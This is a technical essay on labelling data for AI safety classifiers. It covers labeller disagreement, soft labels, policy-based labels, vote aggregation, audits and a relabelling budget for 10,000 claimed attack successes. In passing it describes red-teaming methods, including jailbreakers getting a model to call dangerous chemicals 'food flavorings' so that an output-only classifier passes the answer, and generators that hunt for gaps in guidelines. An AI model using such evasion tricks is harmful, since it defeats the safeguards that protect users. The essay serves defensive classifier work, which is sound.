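| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

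Fleiss' kappa uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works for more than two labellers. The short definition did no better than asking labellers for their opinions. A developer whose labelling policy is only a paragraph long is probably collecting personal opinions without meaning to.

The detailed guidelines clearly worked, but high agreement doesn't make a rule good, since people can agree perfectly on how to apply a crude test. The posts also came from an existing collection. Agreement would presumably fall below 0.78 on posts from a generator that searches for gaps in the guidelines.

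### Where disagreement comes from

Ambiguity can come from the item, the labeller's background or the way the task is defined. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction for images in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*. The ambiguity in their title comes from the task definition, because labellers can agree that a picture shows a painted bird and still disagree about whether a painting counts as a bird.

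The images came from a contest in which people looked for labels that an image classifier had got wrong. Ten people submitted 10,668 different pairs of an image and a label. The researchers collected at least 19 judgements on each pair and called it clear if at least 66% of the answers were "yes" or at least 66% were "no". By this rule, 38.5% of the pairs were ambiguous, even though most of the labels were ordinary words such as "bird", "muffin" and "nurse". Searching for a model's errors may also turn up cases that divide people, but the contest had no comparison group of ordinary images, so it doesn't show how much the search raised the share of ambiguous pairs.

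In text, each source of ambiguity needs a different remedy. The forum comment "Brave of you to publish this" could be encouragement or a jab, and the surrounding conversation may settle which. A word that is a slur in one country and a nickname in another will divide labellers by background, so the developer has to say whose reading to use. Redwood's story about a crate that is about to crush somebody's legs is clear, but labellers need to know whether an injury that hasn't happened yet counts.

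Anthropic ran into the first problem with a classifier that read only a model's answers. Attackers told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, and each training label covers the whole exchange. People attacking the new system found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. That is about half the rate, but with only two cases the difference could be due to chance.

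Small changes to the question can also change the answers. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of image safety, people gave lower harm scores when asked about harm to themselves than when asked about harm to others, and the gap was wider among men than among women. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, three bilingual annotators from the relevant place judge each answer by local laws and social norms, and consult written standards in borderline cases. The same answer can correctly be labelled "safe" in one country and "unsafe" in another.

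### How experts and the public differ

A developer who wants to settle a disputed label could ask experts or take a vote among ordinary people. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) makes it possible to compare the two. The researchers used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited 123 raters in the United States and removed 19 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. The other 104 each rated all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the rating counted as "unsafe".

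A safety expert also labelled every conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the labels. The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of the conversations, including 30% that only the expert labelled "unsafe" and 4% that only the majority did. A few careless people can't explain a majority among 104 raters, so a classifier trained on the public's votes would learn to pass many conversations that the experts labelled unsafe. The comparison doesn't show whether the experts recognised dangers that the public missed or had become overcautious through their work.

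Experts aren't always stricter than the public. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,000 prompts paired with generated images, all of which participants in an earlier contest had submitted as unsafe. They recruited 637 members of the public from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and about 20 to 30 of them rated each pair. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged the pairs, and their majority vote was "unsafe" for only 24%. The researchers deliberately favoured pairs that had split opinion, so this figure isn't the contestants' success rate. Compared with the most common public rating, the policy raters missed many images that the public considered harmful because of bias, but fewer violent or sexually explicit ones.

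Raters' backgrounds explained only part of their disagreement. When asked about harm to themselves, a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White rater, and a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a man, where 50% would mean no difference. Overall reliability was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and people in most groups agreed with one another only slightly more than with outsiders. A panel with one member from each group would still disagree a lot for reasons unrelated to group membership.

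The choice of panel can still change the label. In simulations using 450 bias images, five-person panels drawn from a single group (South Asian, Latinx or Black raters) each flagged 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. A vote across the whole population would label those images safe and leave no sign that one group had consistently objected.

### Five ways to record a 60/40 split

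Suppose 60% of competent readers take "Brave of you to publish this" as an insult and 40% take it as encouragement. The forum has thousands of similar comments and has asked enough people to know that each one splits readers the same way. The developer can record this in five ways.

| Treatment | Recorded label | What the classifier learns | Error that rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Insult | A score near 1 | Blocking comments that 40% find harmless |
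| Soft label | 0.6 | A score near 0.6 | Depends on the threshold |
| Third category | Disputed | To answer "disputed" | Depends on what the operator does with disputed comments |
| Drop the comments | None | Nothing direct, so similar texts decide | Either, and a test set without them won't reveal it |
| Count as harmful | Insult | A score near 1 | Blocking, including comments that most people find harmless |

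A soft label is a probability used in place of a yes or no. If the classifier gives the comment a score of q, its average loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the comment, contradicting 40 readers in 100, and a threshold of 0.7 passes it, contradicting 60. The operator can change this decision later without retraining. With a majority vote, the score is near 1, so the operator loses that option.

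With small panels, majority voting preserves some of the disagreement. A majority of three randomly chosen readers would vote "insult" about 65% of the time, so the records would contain a mixture of labels and the classifier would learn a score of about 0.65. With one reader per comment, it would learn 0.6, the same as with soft labels. A developer with many similar texts can therefore learn how readers split without paying for a large panel on each text, but a rare new attack may have no similar texts to average over.

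Counting disputed comments as harmful gives the same result as majority voting here, but not if the split is reversed. If only 40% of readers see an insult, a majority vote passes the comment, while the cautious rule blocks it and contradicts the other 60%. Redwood made a similar choice when it counted "Unsure" labels as injuries in training. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), which trains an attacking model against a defending one, counts a "controversial" answer as harmful. That guards against a lenient defender, but it also gives the attacker the same reward for a controversial answer as for a clearly unsafe one.

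These error counts take readers' opinions as the standard. On the prescriptive view, the owner might rule that the comment is encouragement and is allowed on the forum. Blocking it would then always be wrong, and the recorded 60% would measure how poorly the labellers had understood the rule.

The rule for settling disagreements can have a large effect on real data. *DisaBench* (2026) tests language models for harm to disabled people, using 525 pairs of prompts and answers. Two annotators disagreed on 143 pairs, and another rater labelled 57 of these harmful and 86 safe. The published rates imply that the annotators had agreed on about 67 harmful pairs, so we can calculate what other rules would have produced.

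| Treatment of the 143 disputed pairs | Share of pairs harmful |
|---|---|
| Count all as safe | 13% |
| Drop them | 17.5% |
| Use the extra rater's ruling | 23.6% |
| Count all as harmful | 40% |

The models' answers are identical in every row, but the harm rate triples. People also disagreed more about some kinds of harm, such as pity, than about physical harm. Dropping disputed pairs would therefore remove more of the evidence about pity and leave a classifier with little to learn from.

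### What a soft label or third category means

Soft labels can express doubt about a single correct answer, so they don't belong only to the descriptive view. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on questions and answers that each had labels from three people and three language models. Instead of counting all six votes equally, the method learns how much weight to give each labeller on each text, choosing weights that help the classifier on the group of texts where it does worst. The resulting classifier was more accurate than those trained on majority votes, only unanimous labels, or simple vote counts.

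The method needs about 1,000 examples with trusted labels to learn the weights, and it assumes that one of the labels on each training example is correct. In one example from the paper, a model explains that people can reach the dark web through the Tor network and warns that this is risky. The paper gives "toxic" as the true label and describes a classifier that passes the answer because it associates the phrase "I must remind you that" with harmless text. But many policies would allow the answer. The weights can help a classifier reproduce the trusted labels, but someone has to choose those labels first.

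With a third category, the operator can at least see that there is a choice to make. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier that labels text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". "Controversial" means that the harm may depend on context or be judged differently in different applications. The operator can choose to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

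Few training examples had a "controversial" label at first, so the team used models to find more. They split the training data in half and trained two versions of the guard on each half, changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one version was strict and the other lenient. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't seen, and any text the two versions disagreed on was labelled "controversial".

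This takes few resources and finds texts near a model's decision boundary, but people may not disagree about those texts. A clear threat in unfamiliar slang could be labeled "controversial" because the models find it hard to classify. A comment that splits readers 60/40 could get a firm "safe" label because both versions miss the insult. Such false "safe" labels are more likely in adversarial data than in ordinary text because the generator is rewarded for finding texts that models wrongly pass.

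The test results show how much the benchmarks' definitions differ. The largest guard's F1 score on ToxicChat prompts was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another safety benchmark, it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose. A guard with a single fixed boundary would lose many points on one benchmark or the other, even if it made no mistakes under its own policy. The report's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark. Using either mode throughout gives about 86, slightly below a competing guard's 87.0. An operator can choose a mode to suit its own policy, but it needs labels made under that policy to know which mode is better.

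### Using a written policy as the oracle

A written policy can supply labels before anyone reads a text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained the predecessors of Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it restricts purifying restricted chemicals and permits explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, and further steps translate, paraphrase or disguise them. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate new training data. The researchers found it essential to list permitted content too, because this limits wrongful refusals.

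The successor still trains on data generated from a constitution. This gives both systems large amounts of labelled text, but the labels, like other requested and inherited labels, can be wrong if the model writes something other than what was requested. The original system filters out accidental refusals, but catching a fluent answer that doesn't fit its category would need a separate check.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models apply the policy at a later stage, by reading it alongside each text they label, so the owner can change a clause and have the same texts relabelled without retraining anything. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them. The larger model succeeded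 on 46.3% of texts and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each. That would be accurate enough to help sort texts, but not to make the model the final authority on their labels.

Even good reference labels go out of date. When OpenAI tested the models on the moderation data that Markov and colleagues had released in 2022, it had to adapt one of its policies to account for later changes. If there is no record of which version of the policy a label follows, nobody can tell whether the label is a mistake or was correct under an older version.

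It also helps to know which clause a label rests on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guidelines they relied on with each label. If two annotators cite the same clause but reach opposite answers, the clause is probably unclear. If they cite different clauses, the policy may need to state which takes priority. If neither can find a relevant clause, the policy has a gap. A judge model can also cite clauses, but OpenAI warns that its models' written reasoning sometimes describes policies other than the one they were given, so somebody should check the citation.

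### Making an unclear rule clearer

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues measured how much room rules leave for interpretation. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude chatbot, and had five language models judge whether real conversations complied. At least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in over 85% for two of them. One of these two requires an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge when the answer is, for example, help with a spreadsheet.

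Courts face the same problem, and the researchers borrowed two of their remedies. One is to tell the judges how to interpret a rule, such as by its literal words or by its purpose. These instructions usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though some helped with one rule and not another.

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. If D(s, C) is the disagreement among reasonable interpreters who apply rule C to case s, the aim is to

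minimise over C: [the largest D(s, C) over all cases s] + λ × (a penalty for undesirable changes).

The researchers gave a model conversations that had caused strong disagreement and asked it to revise the rule. One rule originally said that an answer "must discourage and oppose torture", among other cruelties, and the revision said that it "must not promote or condone" them. A cake recipe arguably fails the old wording, because it doesn't discourage torture, but it satisfies the new one. Average disagreement, measured as entropy, fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on 5,000 other conversations.

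The experiment used one model with 12 different sets of instructions as its interpreters, so the result doesn't show that different models or people would agree as closely. Agreement also doesn't show that a revision matches what the rule's author wanted, since a rule that allowed everything would cause no disagreement. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, an answer that describes torture neutrally could pass the new rule and fail the old one, and a safety team might care about that difference.

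A developer can use precedent to settle disputed labels without rewriting the labelling rules. Courts in the United States generally follow earlier decisions, which limits how later judges can interpret the law. The developer can likewise keep a file of disputed texts with the owner's ruling and reasons, and ask labellers to follow the closest case. This suits distinctions that are easier to illustrate than to define, such as the one between teasing and belittling. But labellers will repeat a bad ruling on every similar text until somebody overturns it.

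### Who can amend the policy?

The formula for rewriting rules searches for the case that causes the most disagreement, and a generator rewarded for fooling a classifier tends to find such cases anyway. Suppose the forum's policy defines an insult as "a statement that belittles another member". The generator's mocking praise gets past the classifier, and labellers split 60/40 on comments like "Brave of you to publish this." If the developer drops these comments as failed attacks, the policy still won't cover mocking praise. If the developer keeps them together, the owner can see the pattern and add a clause, perhaps that praise counts as an insult when its most natural reading belittles the member. Labellers may then agree about this comment, and the generator will search for cases the new clause leaves unclear.

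When competent people disagree about a label because the policy has a gap, the policy's owner should write the clause that fills it. The owner is responsible for what the classifier blocks and can tell users about a change. Labellers and judge models can report the gap, but if they settle it by majority vote, they have in effect changed the policy without the owner knowing. The generator shouldn't write the clause, because its reward depends on the label.

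The classifier's owner also has a stake in the label, because a company can improve its classifier's apparent record by ruling that the attacks it missed were harmless. One protection is to have somebody outside the classifier team make the ruling, without seeing the classifier's score, and publish the reasons. He et al. note that lawmakers answer to voters and courts and leave public records, while the people who write rules for AI have few such constraints.

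Consulting the public can help with general principles. In an earlier Anthropic project, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements about how an AI should behave and voted on them. Some statements contradicted each other, and many were too vague to decide a particular case. For a disputed clause, asking the people it affects most may be more useful, especially if one group keeps reporting a harm that others miss, as some groups did in the image study by Rastogi and colleagues. The owner still has to make the ruling. A new clause can also change the correct label of older examples, including some that every labeller had agreed on.

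## How many examples must be relabelled, and which ones?

A developer should get a second label for each claimed success before training on it as "harmful", but few texts need a third. The second label is most useful from a person or model that doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first labeller. Any remaining labels should go to texts that labellers disagree on and to a random sample of the rest.

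### What one more label buys

In the earlier example, a classifier that missed 1% of harmful text produced 144 claimed successes, but 95 of them (66%) were harmless texts mislabelled as harmful. Suppose a second labeller, who is also wrong 2% of the time, reads all 144 without seeing the first label, and the developer keeps only the texts that this labeller also calls harmful. This keeps 48 of the 49 real successes and about two of the 95 mislabelled texts, so about 4% of the kept texts are mislabelled. Finding the 144 claims meant labelling the 4,800 texts that the classifier had passed, so the check adds only 3% to the number of labels.

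This assumes that the two labellers make unrelated mistakes. If the second labeller repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about 48 of the 95 mislabelled texts stay in the data and make up half of what remains.

| Check on the 144 claims | Real successes kept | Mislabelled texts kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 95 | 66% |
| One independent label | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| One label that repeats half the mistakes | 48 | 48 | 50% |
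| Majority of ten more labellers, all with the same blind spot | 49 | 48 | 49% |

The last row costs ten times as much as the second and does far less good. Independence matters more than the number of votes.

Repeating half the mistakes is a realistic figure for language models. If two labellers have the same error rate e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the second repeats a given mistake of the first is

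e + ρ(1 − e).

Hossain and colleagues had one leading model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each model was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so one would repeat roughly 60% of another's mistakes. On a second set of pairs, about safety, accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60, so one would repeat about 72% of another's mistakes.

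A weaker model can judge more independently, but that may not make it a better check. In the same study, the errors of small open models correlated at only 0.07 with those of leading models. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so by the same reasoning one of them would still repeat about 43% of a leading model's mistakes. It would also wrongly reject many real successes. The second labeller has to be both accurate and independent, which is the main reason to pay a careful person.

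Even unanimous models can be wrong fairly often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 language-inference statements, each already labelled by 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 statements, and their answer matched the human majority on 90.9% of these. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, while human annotators, presumably also in panels of nine, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across the study's three datasets. The model panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%.

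### Comparing labelling schemes

Suppose each labeller is wrong on 10% of texts, independently of the others. The majority of three labellers is wrong when all three are wrong (0.1% of texts) or exactly two are (2.7%), for a total of 2.8%. The developer can get the same result with fewer labels by asking for a third only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the majority when they agree. Two labellers disagree on 18% of texts, so this takes 2.18 labels per text on average.

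| Scheme | Labels per text | Labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 10% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 2.8% |
| Two labels, with a third to break ties | 2.18 | 2.8% |
| Two labels, with a 2%-error auditor to break ties | 2.18 | 1.4% |
| Two labels, dropping disagreements | 2 | 1.2% of those kept |
| Majority of five | 5 | 0.9% |

The auditor is worth paying for because only 18% of the texts reach the auditor. Ziegler and colleagues used this arrangement for their test data. At their 10.2% disagreement rate on adversarial snippets, it takes about 2.1 labels per snippet. Discarding the texts that labellers disagree on looks slightly better still, but it removes 18% of the texts, including most of the ambiguous ones.

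These error rates apply to texts in general. Among claimed successes, a tie-breaking vote can add more errors than it corrects. In the example with 144 claims, the second labeller rejects 94, of which 93 are harmless and one is a real success. A third labeller with a 2% error rate who reads all 94 will restore the real success but also about two harmless texts, so a two-to-one vote for "harmful" is wrong about two-thirds of the time. The second and third votes cancel out, and the text again has the 66% chance of being harmless that it had after the first label. When most claims are false, discarding the disputed texts or sending them to a much more accurate labeller is better than taking another vote from an ordinary one.

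Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for majority voting. If each of 2N + 1 labellers is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(2N + 1, i) p^(2N+1−i) (1 − p)^i, summed over i = 0 to N,

where i is the number of wrong labels and C counts the ways to choose which labellers are wrong. Three labels raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, or from 90% to 97%. If p is below one half, extra labels make the result worse. That can easily happen with a disguised attack. If only 40% of readers notice the threat in a text, one reader gives the right label 40% of the time, a majority of three 35% and a majority of five 32%.

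Voting can also be less accurate than the best labeller alone. If three labellers are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right 91% of the time, so the developer would do better to use only the third, provided the developer knows which labeller that is.

### Estimating who is reliable

Developers often measure labellers' reliability with test questions whose answers they already know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it without known answers. They considered medical records in which several observers might record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

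The method starts by treating the majority label on each text as true and counting how often each labeller disagrees with it, separately for harmful and harmless texts. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each text is harmful, giving more weight to reliable labellers. It uses the new probabilities to improve its estimates of the error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

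Suppose the method has found that a careful labeller calls 90% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones harmful, while two hasty labellers each call 80% of harmful texts and 40% of harmless ones harmful. Both hasty labellers call a new text harmful, and the careful one calls it harmless. If the text is harmful, the chance of these answers is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If half of all texts are harmful, this one has about a 30% chance of being harmful, even though two of the three labellers called it harmful.

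Dawid and Skene's method improves most on majority voting when labellers err more in one direction than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three labels per item from a pool of twelve labellers. When error rates depended on the true class, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 79.4%. With real labellers the gain can be small. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) trained an image classifier on labels from an average of nine workers per image. The classifier's F1 score was 0.433 with majority votes, 0.447 with Dawid and Skene's method and 0.512 with the final, corrected labels.

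The method also assumes that labellers err independently given the true label. If several share a mistake, the method can rate them as reliable and an expert who disagrees with them as unreliable. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three judges, two of them very similar, in which assuming independence produces the wrong answer even when each judge's error rates are known exactly. Kohli found that reliability weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Dawid and Skene's method is therefore better suited to a large group of human labellers who work separately than to a panel of language models.

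### Relabel old examples or label new ones?

A developer with money for 10,000 more labels could check 10,000 existing examples or label 10,000 new ones. Sheng and colleagues compared the two on twelve datasets, to which they added random errors. On the mushroom dataset, relabelling 100 examples worked better than labelling new ones when labellers were right 60% of the time. New examples worked better when labellers were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples to begin with. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label and labellers were right 60% of the time, five labels per example beat one on eleven of the twelve datasets and tied on the other.

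Khetan and colleagues make the best case for labelling new examples. They proved that with a large enough budget and free unlabelled examples, one label per example is the best choice if labellers are right at least 82.5% of the time. Single labels also did better in their experiments, even with much worse labellers. Their algorithm trains a model on the single labels, then rates each labeller by how often they agree with the model.

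That rating would be harmful in adversarial training, because a labeller who correctly identifies attacks that fool the model will constantly disagree with it and so look unreliable. The theorem's other assumptions, that a labeller's error rate doesn't depend on the particular text and that new examples are free, don't fit well either.

Human-written attacks cost much more than labels. Redwood estimated that one successful tool-assisted attack on its original classifier cost about $8, for 13 minutes of a contractor's time, and that 30,000 labels would cost about $10,000, or 33 cents each. An attack therefore cost about as much as 24 labels, or 48 against the final classifier, which took twice as long to fool. Sheng and colleagues tested ratios of example cost to label cost only up to five to one, and the advantage of relabelling grew as the ratio rose. Checking a human-written attack twice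 adds less than 10% to its cost. If a model writes the attacks almost for free, a developer can discard doubtful ones and generate more, as long as this doesn't keep removing the same kind of attack.

The balance is different for test data. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025, *Forest vs Tree*) simulated ways to divide a fixed number of ratings when comparing two models, one of them made deliberately worse. For accuracy against the majority label on toxic comments, the smallest sufficient number was 2,500 ratings, with one rater per comment. To compare how closely the models matched the whole range of opinion, 1,000 ratings were enough, with 120 raters per comment, but that covers only eight comments, far too few to include the tricks an attacker might use. Korn and Welty (2026, *Building better AI benchmarks*) conclude that developers often need more than ten raters per item, but that advice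 suits descriptive labels. A developer testing a classifier against a written policy usually learns more from additional texts than from additional raters.

Spreading the texts among many labellers also helps, because one labeller with an unusual view of sarcasm affects the label of every sarcastic comment they rate. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of calculation for toxic comments that the same people had rated in batches of 20. Taking each person's habits into account raised the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

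### Choosing which texts to relabel

Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling the texts whose existing labels conflict most wastes labels. If labellers are right 60% of the time, a text with 600 "harmful" labels and 400 "harmless" ones is almost certainly harmful, and more labels will leave it just as divided. A text with only three labels, all "harmful", still has a 23% chance of being harmless if the two classes are equally common. Someone who chooses texts by conflict will keep relabelling the first text and never check the second.

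They replaced it with an estimate of how likely the majority label is to change. The calculation starts by treating every possible split among labellers as equally likely, then uses the labels collected so far to find the probability that most labellers would give the other label. That probability is 31% after two "harmful" labels and one "harmless", 6% after three "harmful" labels, and 1.6% after five. The text with the highest probability gets the next label.

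Adding the model's own uncertainty to label uncertainty raised the models' average accuracy over the twelve datasets from 76.4% to 79.5%. Model uncertainty alone gave 78.8%, and giving every example equal attention gave 73.7%. But those label errors were random, whereas an attacker looks for texts that the classifier confidently passes. A rule that sends only uncertain texts to people would therefore skip the best attacks and the harmless texts that the generator has mislabelled. For claimed successes, a more suitable rule is to send people the texts where an independent judge disagrees with the recorded label.

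A developer can also set a target error rate and buy as many labels as are needed to meet it. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a search for the cheapest plan that meets such a target, with a classifier choosing which repeat labels to skip. If the developer has to plan for seven labels per text instead of five to allow for skipping, but the classifier skips 40% of the seven, the developer buys 4.2 labels per text and still saves money.

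### How large should an audit be?

An audit is a random sample that a trusted reader labels afresh to estimate how many labels are wrong. If the reader finds errors in a share s of n texts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

With 20 errors in a sample of 200 texts, the estimated error rate is 10%, give or take about four percentage points. The size of the full dataset hardly affects this margin, so a sample of 200 is nearly as informative about TaeBench's 936,742 rewrites as it would be about 10,000.

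The formula gives a margin of zero if the reader finds no errors, which is too optimistic. The usual substitute is the rule of three. If a share r of all labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen labels are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so if the reader finds no errors in a sample of 200, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of the labels are wrong.

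| Texts audited | Margin of error if 10% are wrong | Upper limit if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | 6% |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | ±1.1 points | 0.1% |

The auditor's own mistakes limit what an audit can show. An auditor who is wrong 2% of the time will report about four errors in a perfectly labelled sample of 200, so a second person should check every apparent error before it counts. That check won't find errors the auditor missed.

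A low overall error rate can also hide a group of claims with many errors. If the generator has found one trick that accounts for 100 of 10,000 claims, a random sample of 200 will contain about two of them. A developer who can sort claims by attack method or topic should audit each group separately. If a random sample of 60 claims from a group contains no errors, that group's error rate is unlikely to exceed about 5%.

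### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

A judge model can label every claim, and people can use a random sample to correct its overall rate. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

harmful share = judge's rate on all texts + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample,

where "harmful" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0.

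Suppose the judge calls 40% of 10,000 claims harmful, and people label a random sample of 200. They find 30 that the judge wrongly called harmful and 10 that it wrongly called harmless. The correction is (10 − 30)/200, or −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 40% to 30%. The margin of error is about 6.0 points, compared with 6.4 from the 200 human labels alone. Using the judge barely narrows the margin because it disagrees with people on a fifth of the sampled claims.

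If the judge and the human labels disagreed on only 10 of the 200, and six of those were false alarms by the judge, the estimate would be 39% with a margin of about three points. Without the judge, the developer would need about 950 human labels to get the same margin. A saving this large requires a very good judge. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can more than halve the number of trusted labels needed.

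*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that probabilities from a language model are more useful than yes-or-no answers in this kind of estimate. Its simulation compares one human vote on each of many items with five votes on each of a fifth as many, for the same budget. The correction depends on the items that people label being chosen at random, as they are here, so a developer who has checked only the texts on which two judges disagreed can't treat the result as typical of the whole set.

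For a developer who already knows the judge's error rates, there is a shorter calculation. If the judge calls a share a of harmless texts and b of harmful texts "harmful", the true harmful share is

(judge's rate − a) / (b − a).

With a judge's rate of 40%, a = 15% and b = 85%, the corrected rate is about 36%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that, unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this correction works even when several judges' errors are correlated. But the error rates must stay the same across the texts, and a new kind of attack may change them.

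A judge's opinion can also reduce the number of people needed to label each text. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), people judged whether images matched descriptions of what parts of a neural network respond to. For most budgets, two raters per image gave the lowest expected error, but one was enough if the calculation started from another model's estimate.

### The cost of searching at random

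Finding failures in ordinary text costs far more than this relabelling. About 0.003% of the sentences that Redwood's original classifier accepted at its strict threshold contained an injury. Redwood estimated that finding one such failure would take about 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000, more than 1,000 times as much as a tool-assisted attack. The tool accounts for only part of the difference, since contractors took 20 minutes per attack without it and 13 with it.

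A failure found by random sampling is a sentence the system would actually have produced, while a contractor's attack may be something it would never write. Random sampling is the only direct way to measure how often failures occur in ordinary use, but it is a very expensive way to measure progress. Ziegler and colleagues put the failure rate at 3.0 in 100,000 before adversarial training and 2.2 in 100,000 after it, with margins of error that reach down to zero. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, each classifier would have needed about six million labels, costing roughly $2 million.

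Failures found by random search need relabelling too. If labellers wrongly mark one harmless sentence in 1,000 as injurious, 30,000 labels will include about 30 false failures and one real one. Relabelling those 31 sentences costs about $10.

### A plan for 10,000 claimed successes

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 claimed successes. The developer has a judge model from a different company, a team of trained labellers and a person who owns the policy. The plan uses these inputs:

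| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are really harmless | 66% | Assumption, from the earlier example |
| Harmful texts that the judge calls harmful | 85% | Assumption |
| Harmless texts that the judge calls harmful | 15% | Assumption |
| Each person's error rate | 5% | Assumption, close to Redwood's experience |
| Relation between different labellers' mistakes | None | Assumption, and the most doubtful one |
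| Policy owner's error rate | 0% | Assumption |
| Cost of a person's label | $0.33 | Redwood's estimate |
| Cost of an owner's ruling | $5 | Assumption |

Two people who are each wrong 5% of the time disagree on 9.5% of texts, which is close to the 10.2% that Redwood measured on adversarial snippets.

People should first label a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 texts to check the judge. If the judge does little better than guessing, as Schwinn and colleagues found on the responses they selected, the developer should stop using it and have a person read every text. Otherwise, the 200 labels count towards the later steps.

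| Texts | Who reads them | Human labels | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | Judge model | 0 | 3,880 called harmful, 6,120 harmless |
| The 3,880 called harmful | One person | 3,880 | 2,795 confirmed, 1,085 rejected |
| The 1,085 rejected | A second person | 1,085 | 901 settled as harmless, 184 disputed |
| 600 at random from the 6,120 | One person, and a second for the 75 or so marked harmful | 675 | 46 confirmed harmful, 29 disputed |
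| 300 at random from the 2,795 confirmed | A second person | 300 | 20 disputed |
| The 233 disputed | Policy's owner | 233 rulings | A final label, and a new clause where the policy has a gap |

The labellers supply 5,940 labels for about $2,000, and the owner's rulings cost about $1,200. The developer gets nearly 3,000 examples labelled harmful, fewer than 2% of them wrongly. The developer also gets about 1,500 checked harmless texts, which can help train the classifier not to treat an attacker's style as evidence of harm.

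The audit of 300 confirmed texts tests the assumption that the first reader's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If the first reader repeats half of the judge's false alarms, about 15% of the confirmed examples will be wrong, and the second reader will dispute about 56 of the 300 instead of 20. The developer should then have a second person read all the confirmed texts. The second reader in the audit should be the person least likely to share the judge's mistakes, because someone who shares them would not notice them.

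The plan's main drawback is that nobody reads 5,520 of the texts that the judge labels harmless. About 460 of these are real attacks that fooled both the classifier and the judge. The sample of 600 should show what kinds of attack these are, and if several use the same trick, a person should read every text that resembles them. None of the unread texts should enter the training data as "harmless", because about one in twelve is harmful.

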